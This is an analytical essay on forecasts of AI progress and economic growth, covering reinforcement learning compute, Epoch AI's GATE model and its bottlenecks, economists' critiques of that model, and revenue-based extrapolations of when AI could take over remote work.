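At first, compute used for reinforcement learning improved models far more than the same amount used for pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. Epoch thought the early reasoning models it studied had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. They improved by roughly as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training.

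Further gains may require much more compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, relying mainly on OpenAI's chart of o1's scores in a mathematics competition. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In GATE's terms, m would then be 0.5, half the lowest value that users can choose.

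Ord's estimate is compatible with the large early gains, because reinforcement learning began on such a small scale that developers could increase it a thousandfold without adding much to the total cost. They can't do that once it costs as much as pre-training. But Epoch AI warned against relying on the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and there were few data points. In another, much smaller experiment, a better algorithm more than doubled the slope.

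Epoch AI's May 2025 essay *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated how long compute for reasoning training could keep growing so quickly. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and had released o3 four months later. The essay estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, when the largest training runs exceeded 10^26. If reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest runs in perhaps a year. It could then grow only as fast as total training compute, which the essay estimated was growing about fourfold a year. The essay said progress might slow at that point, or earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems to train on, but that better data and algorithms might sustain it.

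Evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning did become a major expense, although large laboratories have published few figures. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing firm's article, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the base model. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that the data supplier Scale AI was working mostly on reinforcement learning.

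SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress entirely to later stages of training, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. Epoch thought o3 might instead have started from GPT-4.1, a stronger model, in which case reinforcement learning would explain less of the progress.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that it achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. A FLOP of reinforcement learning would then cost about twice as much. The article's main finding, which draws on Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, supports another of Greenblatt's criticisms. He pointed out that GATE leaves out the compute used for research experiments, which he thought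 exceeded the amount used for training or useful inference.

Total training compute cannot keep growing at its present pace forever. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that it has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that leading laboratories can outgrow the rest of the world for a few more years by taking a larger share of total AI compute. After that, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

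### Whether reasoning models sped up progress

Epoch AI measures general progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's early analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before the change and 15 after it.

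Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a later, more careful test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. The measures were the index, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had clearly accelerated on all of them except WeirdML. A pair of straight lines described the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models.

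WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting. The record before reasoning models was also short, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests.

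Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index grew 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The slowdown that Epoch had thought possible in its 2025 essay does not appear in these data. The best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, just under 15 points a year in both periods.

It is less certain that reasoning models caused the acceleration. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend starts in February or March 2024 according to a fitted break, months before o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning lie on it. Epoch also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its comparison is partly between two periods. Some ordinary models had probably learned from the outputs of reasoning models, which further blurs Epoch's categories. The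 acceleration is well supported for programming and mathematics, but longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and greater inference compute arrived so close together that their effects cannot be separated in the data.

### Three ways to represent the gains

To include the gains from reasoning models, a GATE user can raise the inference limit, speed up software progress or lower the full-automation threshold T. The table shows a plausible change to each setting. It assumes that physical training compute grows fivefold a year and that software progress slows as it approaches GATE's default ceiling. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, that one digital worker needs for the hardest tasks when AI first becomes able to do them.

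| Setting | Full automation first possible | Hardware for one worker on the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Mid-2034 | 65,000 |
| Inference limit raised from 10^5 to 10^7 | Spring 2033 | 10 million |
| Initial software progress raised from 1.7 to 3 times a year | Spring 2033 | 10,000 |
| T lowered from 10^36.5 to 10^35.5 | Spring 2033 | 100,000 |

A higher inference limit and faster software progress each bring the date forward by about 14 months, but a worker costs a thousand times as much with the higher inference limit. That change makes the hardest tasks possible sooner only at an enormous price, while faster software progress also makes workers cheaper because existing chips become more productive.

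There is little reason to raise GATE's inference limit, which is already 100,000 times the minimum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens as its standard mode.

Lowering T is a suitable way to model the one-off jump that Epoch found when reasoning models appeared. However, about half of the tenfold gain came from longer thinking, which GATE already counts through the inference multiplier. Counting only the half that came from training would lower T by half an order of magnitude and bring the date forward by about seven months.

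Faster software progress fits the remaining evidence best because it is the only explanation that produces both a steeper trend and lower prices. If the price of a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten a year and chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar, as *Trends in AI* reports, then better software and lower profit margins account for the remaining factor of 3.4 to 6.7. GATE's default for software is a factor of 1.7.

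GATE applies software progress equally to every task. But when Epoch compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, about a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken.

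## How automated tasks become economic growth

GATE's third module calculates how much the world economy produces with the digital workers. The main obstacle to growth in this module is the task bottleneck. A country with unlimited free bookkeeping would still need nurses and plumbers, and its output would increasingly depend on how many of them it had. Economists call such limits Baumol effects, after William Baumol, who explained why live music and other services become relatively expensive as factories grow more productive.

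### People, digital workers and capital

On any task that AI can do, GATE treats a digital worker and a person as interchangeable. The labour that goes into task i is

- X_i = L_i + N_i if AI can do the task;
- X_i = L_i if it cannot.

L_i is the number of people on the task and N_i the number of digital workers. The model then combines all the tasks into a single quantity, effective labour (E):

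E = (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The integral runs over every task, from the easiest at 0 to the hardest at 1. The substitution parameter ρ is always negative, which makes the tasks complements, so plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. The more negative ρ is, the more a shortage reduces output. The default is −0.65, and users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2.

Effective labour and ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, together produce world output (Y):

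Y = A × E^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is the capital and A is the general level of technology, which GATE holds constant. F stands for things that nobody can make more of, such as land. By default α is 0.35 and μ is 0, so land and natural resources place no limit on growth unless the user changes the setting. Putting the equations together gives

Y = A × [∫_0^f (L_i + N_i)^ρ di + ∫_f^1 L_i^ρ di]^((1−α−μ)/ρ) × K^α × F^μ

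The first integral covers the share f of tasks that AI can do, and the second covers the rest. Only people contribute to the second, and their number grows by just 0.25% a year.

The evidence for ρ is indirect. The *GATE* paper bases its default value on a review of studies of the American economy, which put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour between 0.45 and 0.87. Those values correspond to a ρ of −1.22 and −0.15, and the default lies near the middle. But the studies measured how well machines replace workers in general, not how well more of one task, such as accounting, makes up for a shortage of another, such as nursing.

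### How much the bottleneck allows

Suppose digital workers become so plentiful on a share f of the tasks that those tasks never hold anything up. Because ρ is negative, a huge number raised to the power ρ is close to zero. The first integral vanishes, and the people on the remaining tasks set the limit:

E = (1 − f)^(1/ρ) × number of people on each remaining task

With ρ at −0.65, the exponent 1/ρ is −1.54. If AI does half the tasks and the displaced workers stay idle, effective labour rises by a factor of 0.5^(−1.54), or 2.9. If they all move to the other half, each of those tasks has twice as many workers, and the factor doubles to 5.8. The table gives the same limits for other shares of automated tasks, along with the effect on output if capital stays constant.

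| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | Effective labour, displaced workers idle | Effective labour, all workers move | Output, displaced workers idle | Output, all workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times | 2.0 times | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times | 10 times | 45 times |

If investment lets capital grow in step with output, output eventually rises by the same factor as effective labour. This gain is relative to an economy in which people do every task. GATE starts with AI already able to do 10% of tasks, so part of the gain comes before the model's starting point. From that point, AI that does half of all tasks can raise effective labour by a factor of 2.5 or 4.4.

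These limits apply to the level of output, and they don't rule out very fast growth before output reaches them. Suppose that AI takes over another 8% of all tasks within a year, that the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and that nobody adds any capital. If AI could do 30% of tasks at the start of the year, output grows by 22%. If it could do 50%, output grows by 33%, and if it could do 70%, by 67%. The gain is larger when AI can already do more, because the same 8% is then a larger share of the work that still depends on people.

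Once AI can do every task, the bottleneck is gone, and output can grow as fast as the world adds computing power and capital. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE probably makes poor predictions from about this point on. For example, training compute falls to zero because the model's only use for training is to automate more tasks.

### How the planner decides

The speed of automation depends on how the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and effective compute between training and running digital workers. The aim is to make the following sum over all future years as large as possible:

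∫ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and g is population growth. The discount rate β is 5% a year, so the near future counts for more than the distant future. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When their consumption doubles, another dollar is worth 37% as much to them. This discourages the planner from sacrificing consumption today, since the benefits go mostly to people who will be much better off. In the default run, the returns on AI are so large that the planner makes the sacrifice anyway.

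A computer has to search for the best plan because no formula gives it. The computer starts with a guess for five choices in each of 160 years, 800 numbers in all, and adjusts them until the household's lifetime welfare stops rising. The search can go wrong at unusual settings. Because a planner makes the decisions instead of a market, the model produces no wages or interest rates that economists could check against real ones.

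### The default run

According to Potlogea and Ho, the model's planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, partly by reducing investment in ordinary capital. By 2027 the economy grows by 23% a year. Annual growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50 to 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho expected the model to predict explosive growth, but they were surprised by such large effects so long before full automation.

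Given the bottleneck, economic growth of 20 to 30% a year requires AI to take over about 8% of all tasks each year. On the sloping part of GATE's automation curve, that requires effective training compute to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. Recently it has grown by a factor closer to ten. Under GATE's assumptions, growth at these rates therefore needs no acceleration in AI progress, provided that there are enough chips to run the digital workers and that companies use these workers as soon as they can.

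The default settings also suggest why the boom starts so soon. The model's initial stock of computing power can perform 10^28 FLOP a year, about 200 times as much as the largest training run had used. With the full allowance for inference, further automation begins when training compute reaches slightly more than 10^28 eFLOP. A planner who gives the whole stock to a single training run gets there in about a year. The planner gives up little output in the meantime, because the tasks that AI can already do need only a small part of the stock. Real developers compete for chips, and none could claim the whole world's supply.

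Full automation follows in the mid-2030s. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), the economist Seth Benzell says the default settings put it in "2040 or 2035". The AI Futures Project's reading of 2034 and an extrapolation of recent growth in compute both support the earlier year.

In a comment that Cunningham (2025) quotes in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Erdil said he didn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, a rate that would make the economy 14 times as large. He wrote that the model gave such growth at some reasonable settings, but "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer".

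### Three brakes on growth

Epoch thought GATE's default results were far too aggressive and looked for forces that might moderate them. Potlogea and Ho switched on all three of the model's optional settings for this purpose at once.

When a company improves a chip or an algorithm, competitors learn from it, so the company captures only part of the benefit and does less research than would be best for everyone. GATE represents this with a research wedge, a setting that makes the planner undervalue research. Potlogea and Ho set it to 10, so the planner values each dollar of research at ten cents.

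Another setting adds investor doubt. The planner no longer knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and considers several automation curves that follow the same path until some level off. In this run, the planner assigns a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and 50% to it reaching 100%.

The last setting stops people from changing jobs. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it never move to another.

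With all three in place, the economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. Explosive growth still begins around the time of full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks constrain growth less than they had thought.

The test is weaker than it looks because two of the three brakes have little effect at that point. GATE's exponent on research spending is only 0.14, so treating a dollar as ten cents lowers the perceived return on extra research by just 28%. (The formula printed in the *GATE* paper would raise the return, apparently because it omits a division by the wedge.) The wedge also does not affect spending on chips. Investor doubt disappears once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, because the planner can then rule out the curve that levels off there, so by 40% the planner is again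 certain of full automation. Earlier doubt has slowed the build-up of chips, but it no longer holds back new investment.

Barring workers from changing jobs has a larger effect. If AI goes from doing 40% of tasks to 48% in a year and capital stays constant, output grows by 27% when the displaced workers change jobs and by 15% when they don't.

A harsher test combines the ban with a much stricter bottleneck. At a ρ of −5, the lowest value GATE allows, a yearly step of 8% still produces growth of 10 to 15% in the middle of the process if people move to the remaining tasks. If they don't, growth stays below 3% until AI can do about 60% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho report that much stricter bottlenecks usually fail to prevent a large acceleration, which is consistent with the result when people move. Combining the ban with such a bottleneck could prevent that acceleration for a long time.

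This combination is unlikely, though. A ρ of −5 is far outside the range that GATE's developers drew on, and people do change occupations, although slowly and at a cost. Their immobility might delay growth by some years, but it probably wouldn't last for decades.

### Why the planner spends so much

Investors have spent far less than the $25 trillion the planner would have spent in 2025 alone. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together reported capital spending of about $400 billion for 2025, not all of it on AI, and early in 2026 they planned to spend around $650 billion that year. Even the larger sum is less than 3% of the planner's figure. World output grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its usual rate, and growth did not visibly accelerate in 2026.

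Epoch replies in its documentation that the gap is expected, because the model calculates the best allocation from the first year onwards instead of starting from what people are doing. Potlogea and Ho go further, suggesting that the world may be investing too little. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that sum. Bringing full automation forward by even a year could therefore justify enormous spending.

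This argument depends on the planner being sure of the payoff and receiving all of it. Real investors have doubts about both. But when Potlogea and Ho added the research wedge, initial investment barely changed, and when they added investor doubt as well, it fell only to about 15% of world output, or more than $16 trillion. They suggest that actual investment may also be lower because investors expect regulation or special taxes on AI profits, worry about the cost of robots, or find it hard to believe in something so far outside their experience. They say the difference is still "not entirely clear" to them.

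Optimal investment in the model is about 40 times actual investment, so either investors are spending far too little or the model leaves out something they can see. Potlogea and Ho allow for both possibilities but still count the result as some evidence that current spending is too low. That evidence is weak, because the model assumes that enough compute will automate everything, and a cautious investor would doubt that assumption.

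The forecast for 2027 assumes that the world spent tens of trillions of dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026, which it did not. If growth in 2027 is ordinary, the planner's spending path will have been wrong, but that result will hardly test the production function.

Benzell had anticipated this problem about a year before the podcast, when he told Besiroglu that GATE should let users set the saving rate themselves, so they could enter what the world actually invests and see the results. He also thought that modeling a single household with perfect foresight was the wrong way to determine investment. In GATE, income shifts from workers to owners of capital on an unprecedented scale, and the two groups may save very different shares of their income. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits.

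### Objections from economists

Benzell and his co-host, the economist Andrey Fradkin, both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimates. When Benzell tried to construct a case for such growth, he found that even if AI could immediately do all remote work, and remote work made up a quarter of all work, companies would have to automate nearly all of it within two years. There would be too little time to build new factories and machines with the proceeds.

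They also complained that the model hardly allows slow growth. Even with the most pessimistic settings he could enter, Benzell got growth of 10% in 2030. Users can partly address this by capping the share of tasks that AI will ever do at, say, 80%. But according to the documentation, the results up to that point generally look similar as long as the share is large enough. Potlogea and Ho defend the lack of further brakes by arguing that one can always add bottlenecks until a model gives the desired answer. That is a reasonable worry, but one can equally get the desired answer by leaving out a bottleneck that plainly exists.

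Their more fundamental criticism is of ρ, a single number that sets how well any task can substitute for any other. Clipping hedges and pouring lattes are therefore as substitutable as any other pair of tasks. Benzell argued that most tasks may substitute for one another quite well, but the few that don't will hold back the economy, so he advised users to choose a value that allows less substitution than the default. Fradkin partly defended GATE's developers, saying that macroeconomists make assumptions like this all the time.

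In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub objected that the relationship between people and AI will change. An AI system that handles routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a better system may supervise the professional or do the whole job. Golub considered this one of the most important things to change in the model, because a ρ that varies over time or across the economy could alter its main predictions. The *GATE* paper concedes the point and leaves it to future versions.

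It is hard to say whether the change would make growth come earlier or later. If the last human tasks were unusually hard to do without, growth would come later than GATE predicts. But GATE doesn't let AI help people with tasks it can't do alone. A doctor with an AI assistant is exactly as productive in GATE as one without, so the model misses any growth from AI assistance before automation.

Golub also disliked the idea, central to the paper, that AI turns labour into something an economy can accumulate. He pointed out that companies switch digital workers on and off as needed, and that algorithms and chips are what accumulate. According to the paper, the idea is a metaphor and other ways of writing the model should give similar results, so the dispute affects how economists understand GATE more than what it predicts.

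### What the production function leaves out

The launch post, *GATE*, acknowledges that the model leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work. Fradkin compared building these robots to replacing the world's cars with electric ones, which is still far from complete. Benzell added that full automation would require replacing most existing capital with different machinery, whereas GATE treats all ordinary capital as the same.

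GATE also assumes that the economy uses AI as soon as it becomes capable and cheap enough. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that the model ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions, and so can't show what would happen if AI did not take off rapidly. The *GATE* paper gives law as an example, because a country may require human lawyers and judges whatever AI can do. Fradkin mentioned that companies in every industry often spend years reorganising themselves around a new technology before their output rises.

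How much this omission matters depends on how fast AI spreads. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a conversation between Sevilla and his colleague Yafah Edelman, one of them says that adoption has been extraordinarily fast so far and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared. But a company can adopt AI quickly without reorganising its work around it, and the large gains in GATE come from replacing workers altogether.

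Other omissions make growth too slow. Because the model holds A constant, its billions of digital workers invent nothing except better chips and algorithms. As Benzell and Fradkin noted, AI in the model can't make a factory's heating more efficient. The developers left out such progress partly because, if AI did research in every field, consumption could become infinite in a finite time and the planner's problem would have no sensible solution. Greenblatt thought the model in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation.

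Potlogea and Ho find it reassuring that criticism comes from both directions. This shows that the developers didn't choose every assumption to favour growth, but not that the errors cancel. The errors probably matter at different times. A lack of robots and slow adoption would mainly delay the start of rapid growth, while inventions missing from the model would matter most after AI had automated much of research.

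### How GATE compares with other forecasts

GATE is unusual among the 14 forecasts in Cunningham's table, which were published between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than three percentage points to yearly growth, and in most it adds less than one and a half. The two exceptions are GATE, at 30%, and a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which growth reaches 18% a year.

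The production function explains little of this gap. Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, also divides the economy into tasks. He assumes that AI will affect 20% of them and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With savings of 27% on labour costs for each, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. If AI provided unlimited labour for the same 4.6% of tasks in GATE, output would rise by about 8%, or 0.8% a year. That is around ten times Acemoglu's figure, mainly because digital workers in GATE can cost almost nothing, but it is still far below explosive growth.

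Korinek and Suh treat tasks as complements, as GATE does, and get 18% growth by assuming full automation within 20 years. Most of the difference between economists' estimates and GATE's therefore comes from assumptions about how much work AI will be able to do, and how soon. Economists who extrapolate from the AI of 2023 or 2024 predict little growth because they assume AI will automate few tasks.

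More recent work has moved towards presenting both modest and very rapid growth as possibilities. In a September paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15% a year. That is close to the 12% GATE gives when 40% of tasks are automated and all the factors that slow growth are included. The agreement only modestly supports either model, because both derive growth from the share of work that AI takes over.

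Not every model in which AI fully replaces workers produces such numbers. The research organisation RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which autonomous AI can replace them completely. On average, annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher in the second, which RAND calls an upper bound on the economic benefit.

### What the module does to timelines

The production module can only make automation happen sooner, because part of the extra output pays for more AI. A strict bottleneck weakens this feedback loop, but it doesn't raise the threshold for full automation or reverse progress towards it.

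According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median estimate for when American growth will exceed 5% a year was 30 to 35 years away or more, around 2055 to 2060. In the default run, however, world growth passes that rate by 2027. The same production function could produce either date, because its growth rate depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks. The extra decades must come from the module's inputs, including how soon AI can do more of the work and how much investors will spend to make that possible.

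## Extrapolating AI revenue to the value of remote work

Erdil begins his case for late dates with AI revenue. He objects that people who expect AI to take over remote work within a few years often extrapolate a trend without saying which one. They reason that AI has improved enormously in five years and can't have much further to go. No test measures how much remote work AI could do. Workers' share of American income has changed so slowly that extending its trend would put automation a century or more away. Most people seem to be extrapolating how impressive AI looks, but nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most jobs.

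Erdil thought revenue was the most reliable trend available. He chose Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories.

### The $20 trillion threshold

Erdil used the total wages of the people AI would replace as the end point of the extrapolation. American workers receive about 60% of national output, and the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces a quarter of world output, so Erdil multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion, then cut this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

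The cut is a reasonable judgement call. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total wages at about $50 trillion, so Erdil's figure implies that remote work accounts for 40% of them. Benzell's rough assumption that remote work is a quarter of all work would put its wages at $12.5 trillion.

In late 2024, Nvidia's revenue was running at about $140 billion a year. It would have to double just over seven times to reach $20 trillion, and Erdil's exponential extrapolation implies that this would take seven or eight years.

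He considered that unrealistic. Since early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, Nvidia's revenue had grown in a straight line, adding about $20 billion each quarter to the annualized figure (a quarter's revenue multiplied by four). Extending that line gives about 250 years, which he thought far too pessimistic. He settled on a curve between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

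Erdil used the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and then growth slowed tenfold. By his count, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

He put the median at 20 years and the chance of full automation within ten years at 30%. The median is based on both the revenue curve and a separate estimate of the computing power that AI workers would need, which gives a similar date.

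### How much slowdown it takes

Erdil wrote that the 30% figure affects the date but not the broader conclusion, because "anything pricing in some slowdown" would give multi-decade timelines. This is easy to check. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, seven doublings take

1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ + r⁶ years

If the growth rate falls by 30% per doubling, r is 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. The table counts from early 2025.

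| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Time for seven doublings | Year reached | Yearly growth during the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 years | 2032 | 100% |
| 15% | 12 years | 2037 | 30% |
| 30% | 26 years | 2051 | 8.5% |
| 50% | 127 years | 2152 | 1.1% |

The claim is wrong, because a fall of 15% per doubling is a substantial slowdown and still gives only 12 years. Reaching 20 years requires a fall of about 25%. Erdil could answer that industries usually slow down by at least that much, as the internet did, but then the conclusion depends on the size of the slowdown.

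The choice of threshold also matters more when growth is slower. Lowering it from $20 trillion to $12.5 trillion brings the date forward by about eight months under the exponential curve, but by six years under the 30% curve, because the last doubling on that curve takes eight and a half years.

That last doubling fits poorly with the rest of Erdil's view. Revenue would be growing by 8.5% a year while AI took over the second half of all remote work, yet he expects broad automation to pay for more chips and factories and so speed up the whole economy. If he is right, the curve probably rises too slowly towards the end. He also makes an error in the other direction by keeping the threshold fixed. If wages grew by 5% a year, including inflation, the threshold would be 2.7 times as high after 20 years.

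### Nvidia's revenue since the essay

Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024, according to AlphaStreet's *NVDA Earnings*. A year later Nvidia reported $57.0 billion, up 62%. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) gives $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026. Growth had sped up by the quarter to October 2026, when Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier.

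The next table compares these results with Erdil's three curves, all starting from the October 2024 quarter. The exponential and intermediate curves double in the first year, and the linear one adds $20 billion of annualized revenue every quarter.

| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Growth in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $70 billion | $140 billion | 100% |
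| Intermediate | $70 billion | $114 billion | 62% |
| Linear | $55 billion | $75 billion | 36% |
| Actual | $57 billion | $116 billion | 103% |

Nvidia's revenue stayed close to the straight line for the first year and grew exponentially in the second. It is now almost exactly where Erdil's intermediate curve predicts, but this is a coincidence, because the curve's growth rate falls as revenue rises and Nvidia's growth rate rose. In the latest quarter Nvidia added nearly $80 billion of annualized revenue, four times as much as the straight line predicts.

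Nvidia's annualized revenue is now about $463 billion, 5.4 doublings short of $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would reach that level in early 2032, about when Erdil's exponential curve would have. If the growth rate instead falls by 30% with each doubling from now on, the date is late 2040. The same slowdown starting in early 2025 gave 2051. Starting the slowdown less than two years later brings the date forward by about ten years, because the longest doublings, at the end, are no longer needed.

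The comparison with the internet can't yet show whether the slowdown is coming. Internet revenue had reached $800 billion, roughly $1.5 trillion in today's money, before its growth collapsed, and Nvidia's revenue is less than a third of that.

Nvidia expects slower growth. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that the company forecasts growth of about 75% for the year ending in January 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70%. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, which has an extra week. Without that week, the forecast would be about $121 billion, only 4% above the previous quarter.

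Slowing from 103% to 75% growth a year lengthens the doubling time from just under 12 months to 15, so the number of doublings per year falls by about a fifth. If that rate kept falling by a fifth with each doubling, revenue would reach the threshold around 2036. One company's guidance for one year is weak evidence, but the calculation shows that growth could slow meaningfully and revenue could still reach the threshold before the 2040s.

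### What customers pay for AI

Revenue at companies that sell AI has grown faster than Nvidia's. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the annualized revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of frontier models. The total rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. It grew at a yearly rate of 4.7 times in 2025 and 7.5 times so far in 2026, both well above even the exponential curve.

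Few forecasters expected this. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, thought the two companies would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the companies had already passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies at the end of the year may be too high.

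Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI, by contrast, regained momentum with new models, price cuts and AI agents, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

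Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined annualized revenue of about $130 billion, according to more recent estimates. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that Anthropic reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July, and FutureSearch's *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be* puts OpenAI at nearly $50 billion at the end of September. The sum is only approximate because, when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay and OpenAI counts only its own share.

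From $130 billion, revenue would have to double a little more than seven times to reach $20 trillion, about as many times as Nvidia's had to when Erdil wrote. If revenue keeps tripling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in the middle of 2031. If growth starts at that pace but falls by 30% with each doubling, revenue will get there in 2045, Erdil's original median. So even after such rapid growth, someone who accepts his slowdown can keep his date by extrapolating the revenue of AI companies instead of Nvidia's.

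Whether the slowdown is likely depends on what caused the acceleration. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough around the end of 2025 for a large new group of customers to pay for them. ChatGPT similarly helped raise OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023, but revenue only tripled the next year. On this view, AI revenue grows in a series of S-shaped curves, each rising steeply and then flattening as a product reaches most of its market. Long-run growth then depends on how many more such products AI can support, which can't be predicted from revenue figures.

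Software companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely keep doubling every year, and the largest technology companies now grow by 20 to 30% a year. OpenAI has also planned for slower growth. In February 2026 it forecast more than $280 billion of revenue for 2030, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. Reaching that from nearly $50 billion would take growth of just under 60% a year. Erdil's intermediate curve, which starts with revenue tripling, would reach the same figure around the end of 2028. But OpenAI made the forecast before its revenue accelerated, and companies' four-year plans are often badly wrong.

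You and Bye calculate that if revenue keeps tripling every year, it will equal the size of the world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation is useful because it shows that within about six years, either growth will slow markedly or AI will transform the economy.

### Nvidia's sales as a measure of automation

When Sharmake reposted Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that Nvidia's revenue measures the resources going into AI rather than what AI produces. Companies buy chips because they expect AI to be useful later, and they can be wrong.

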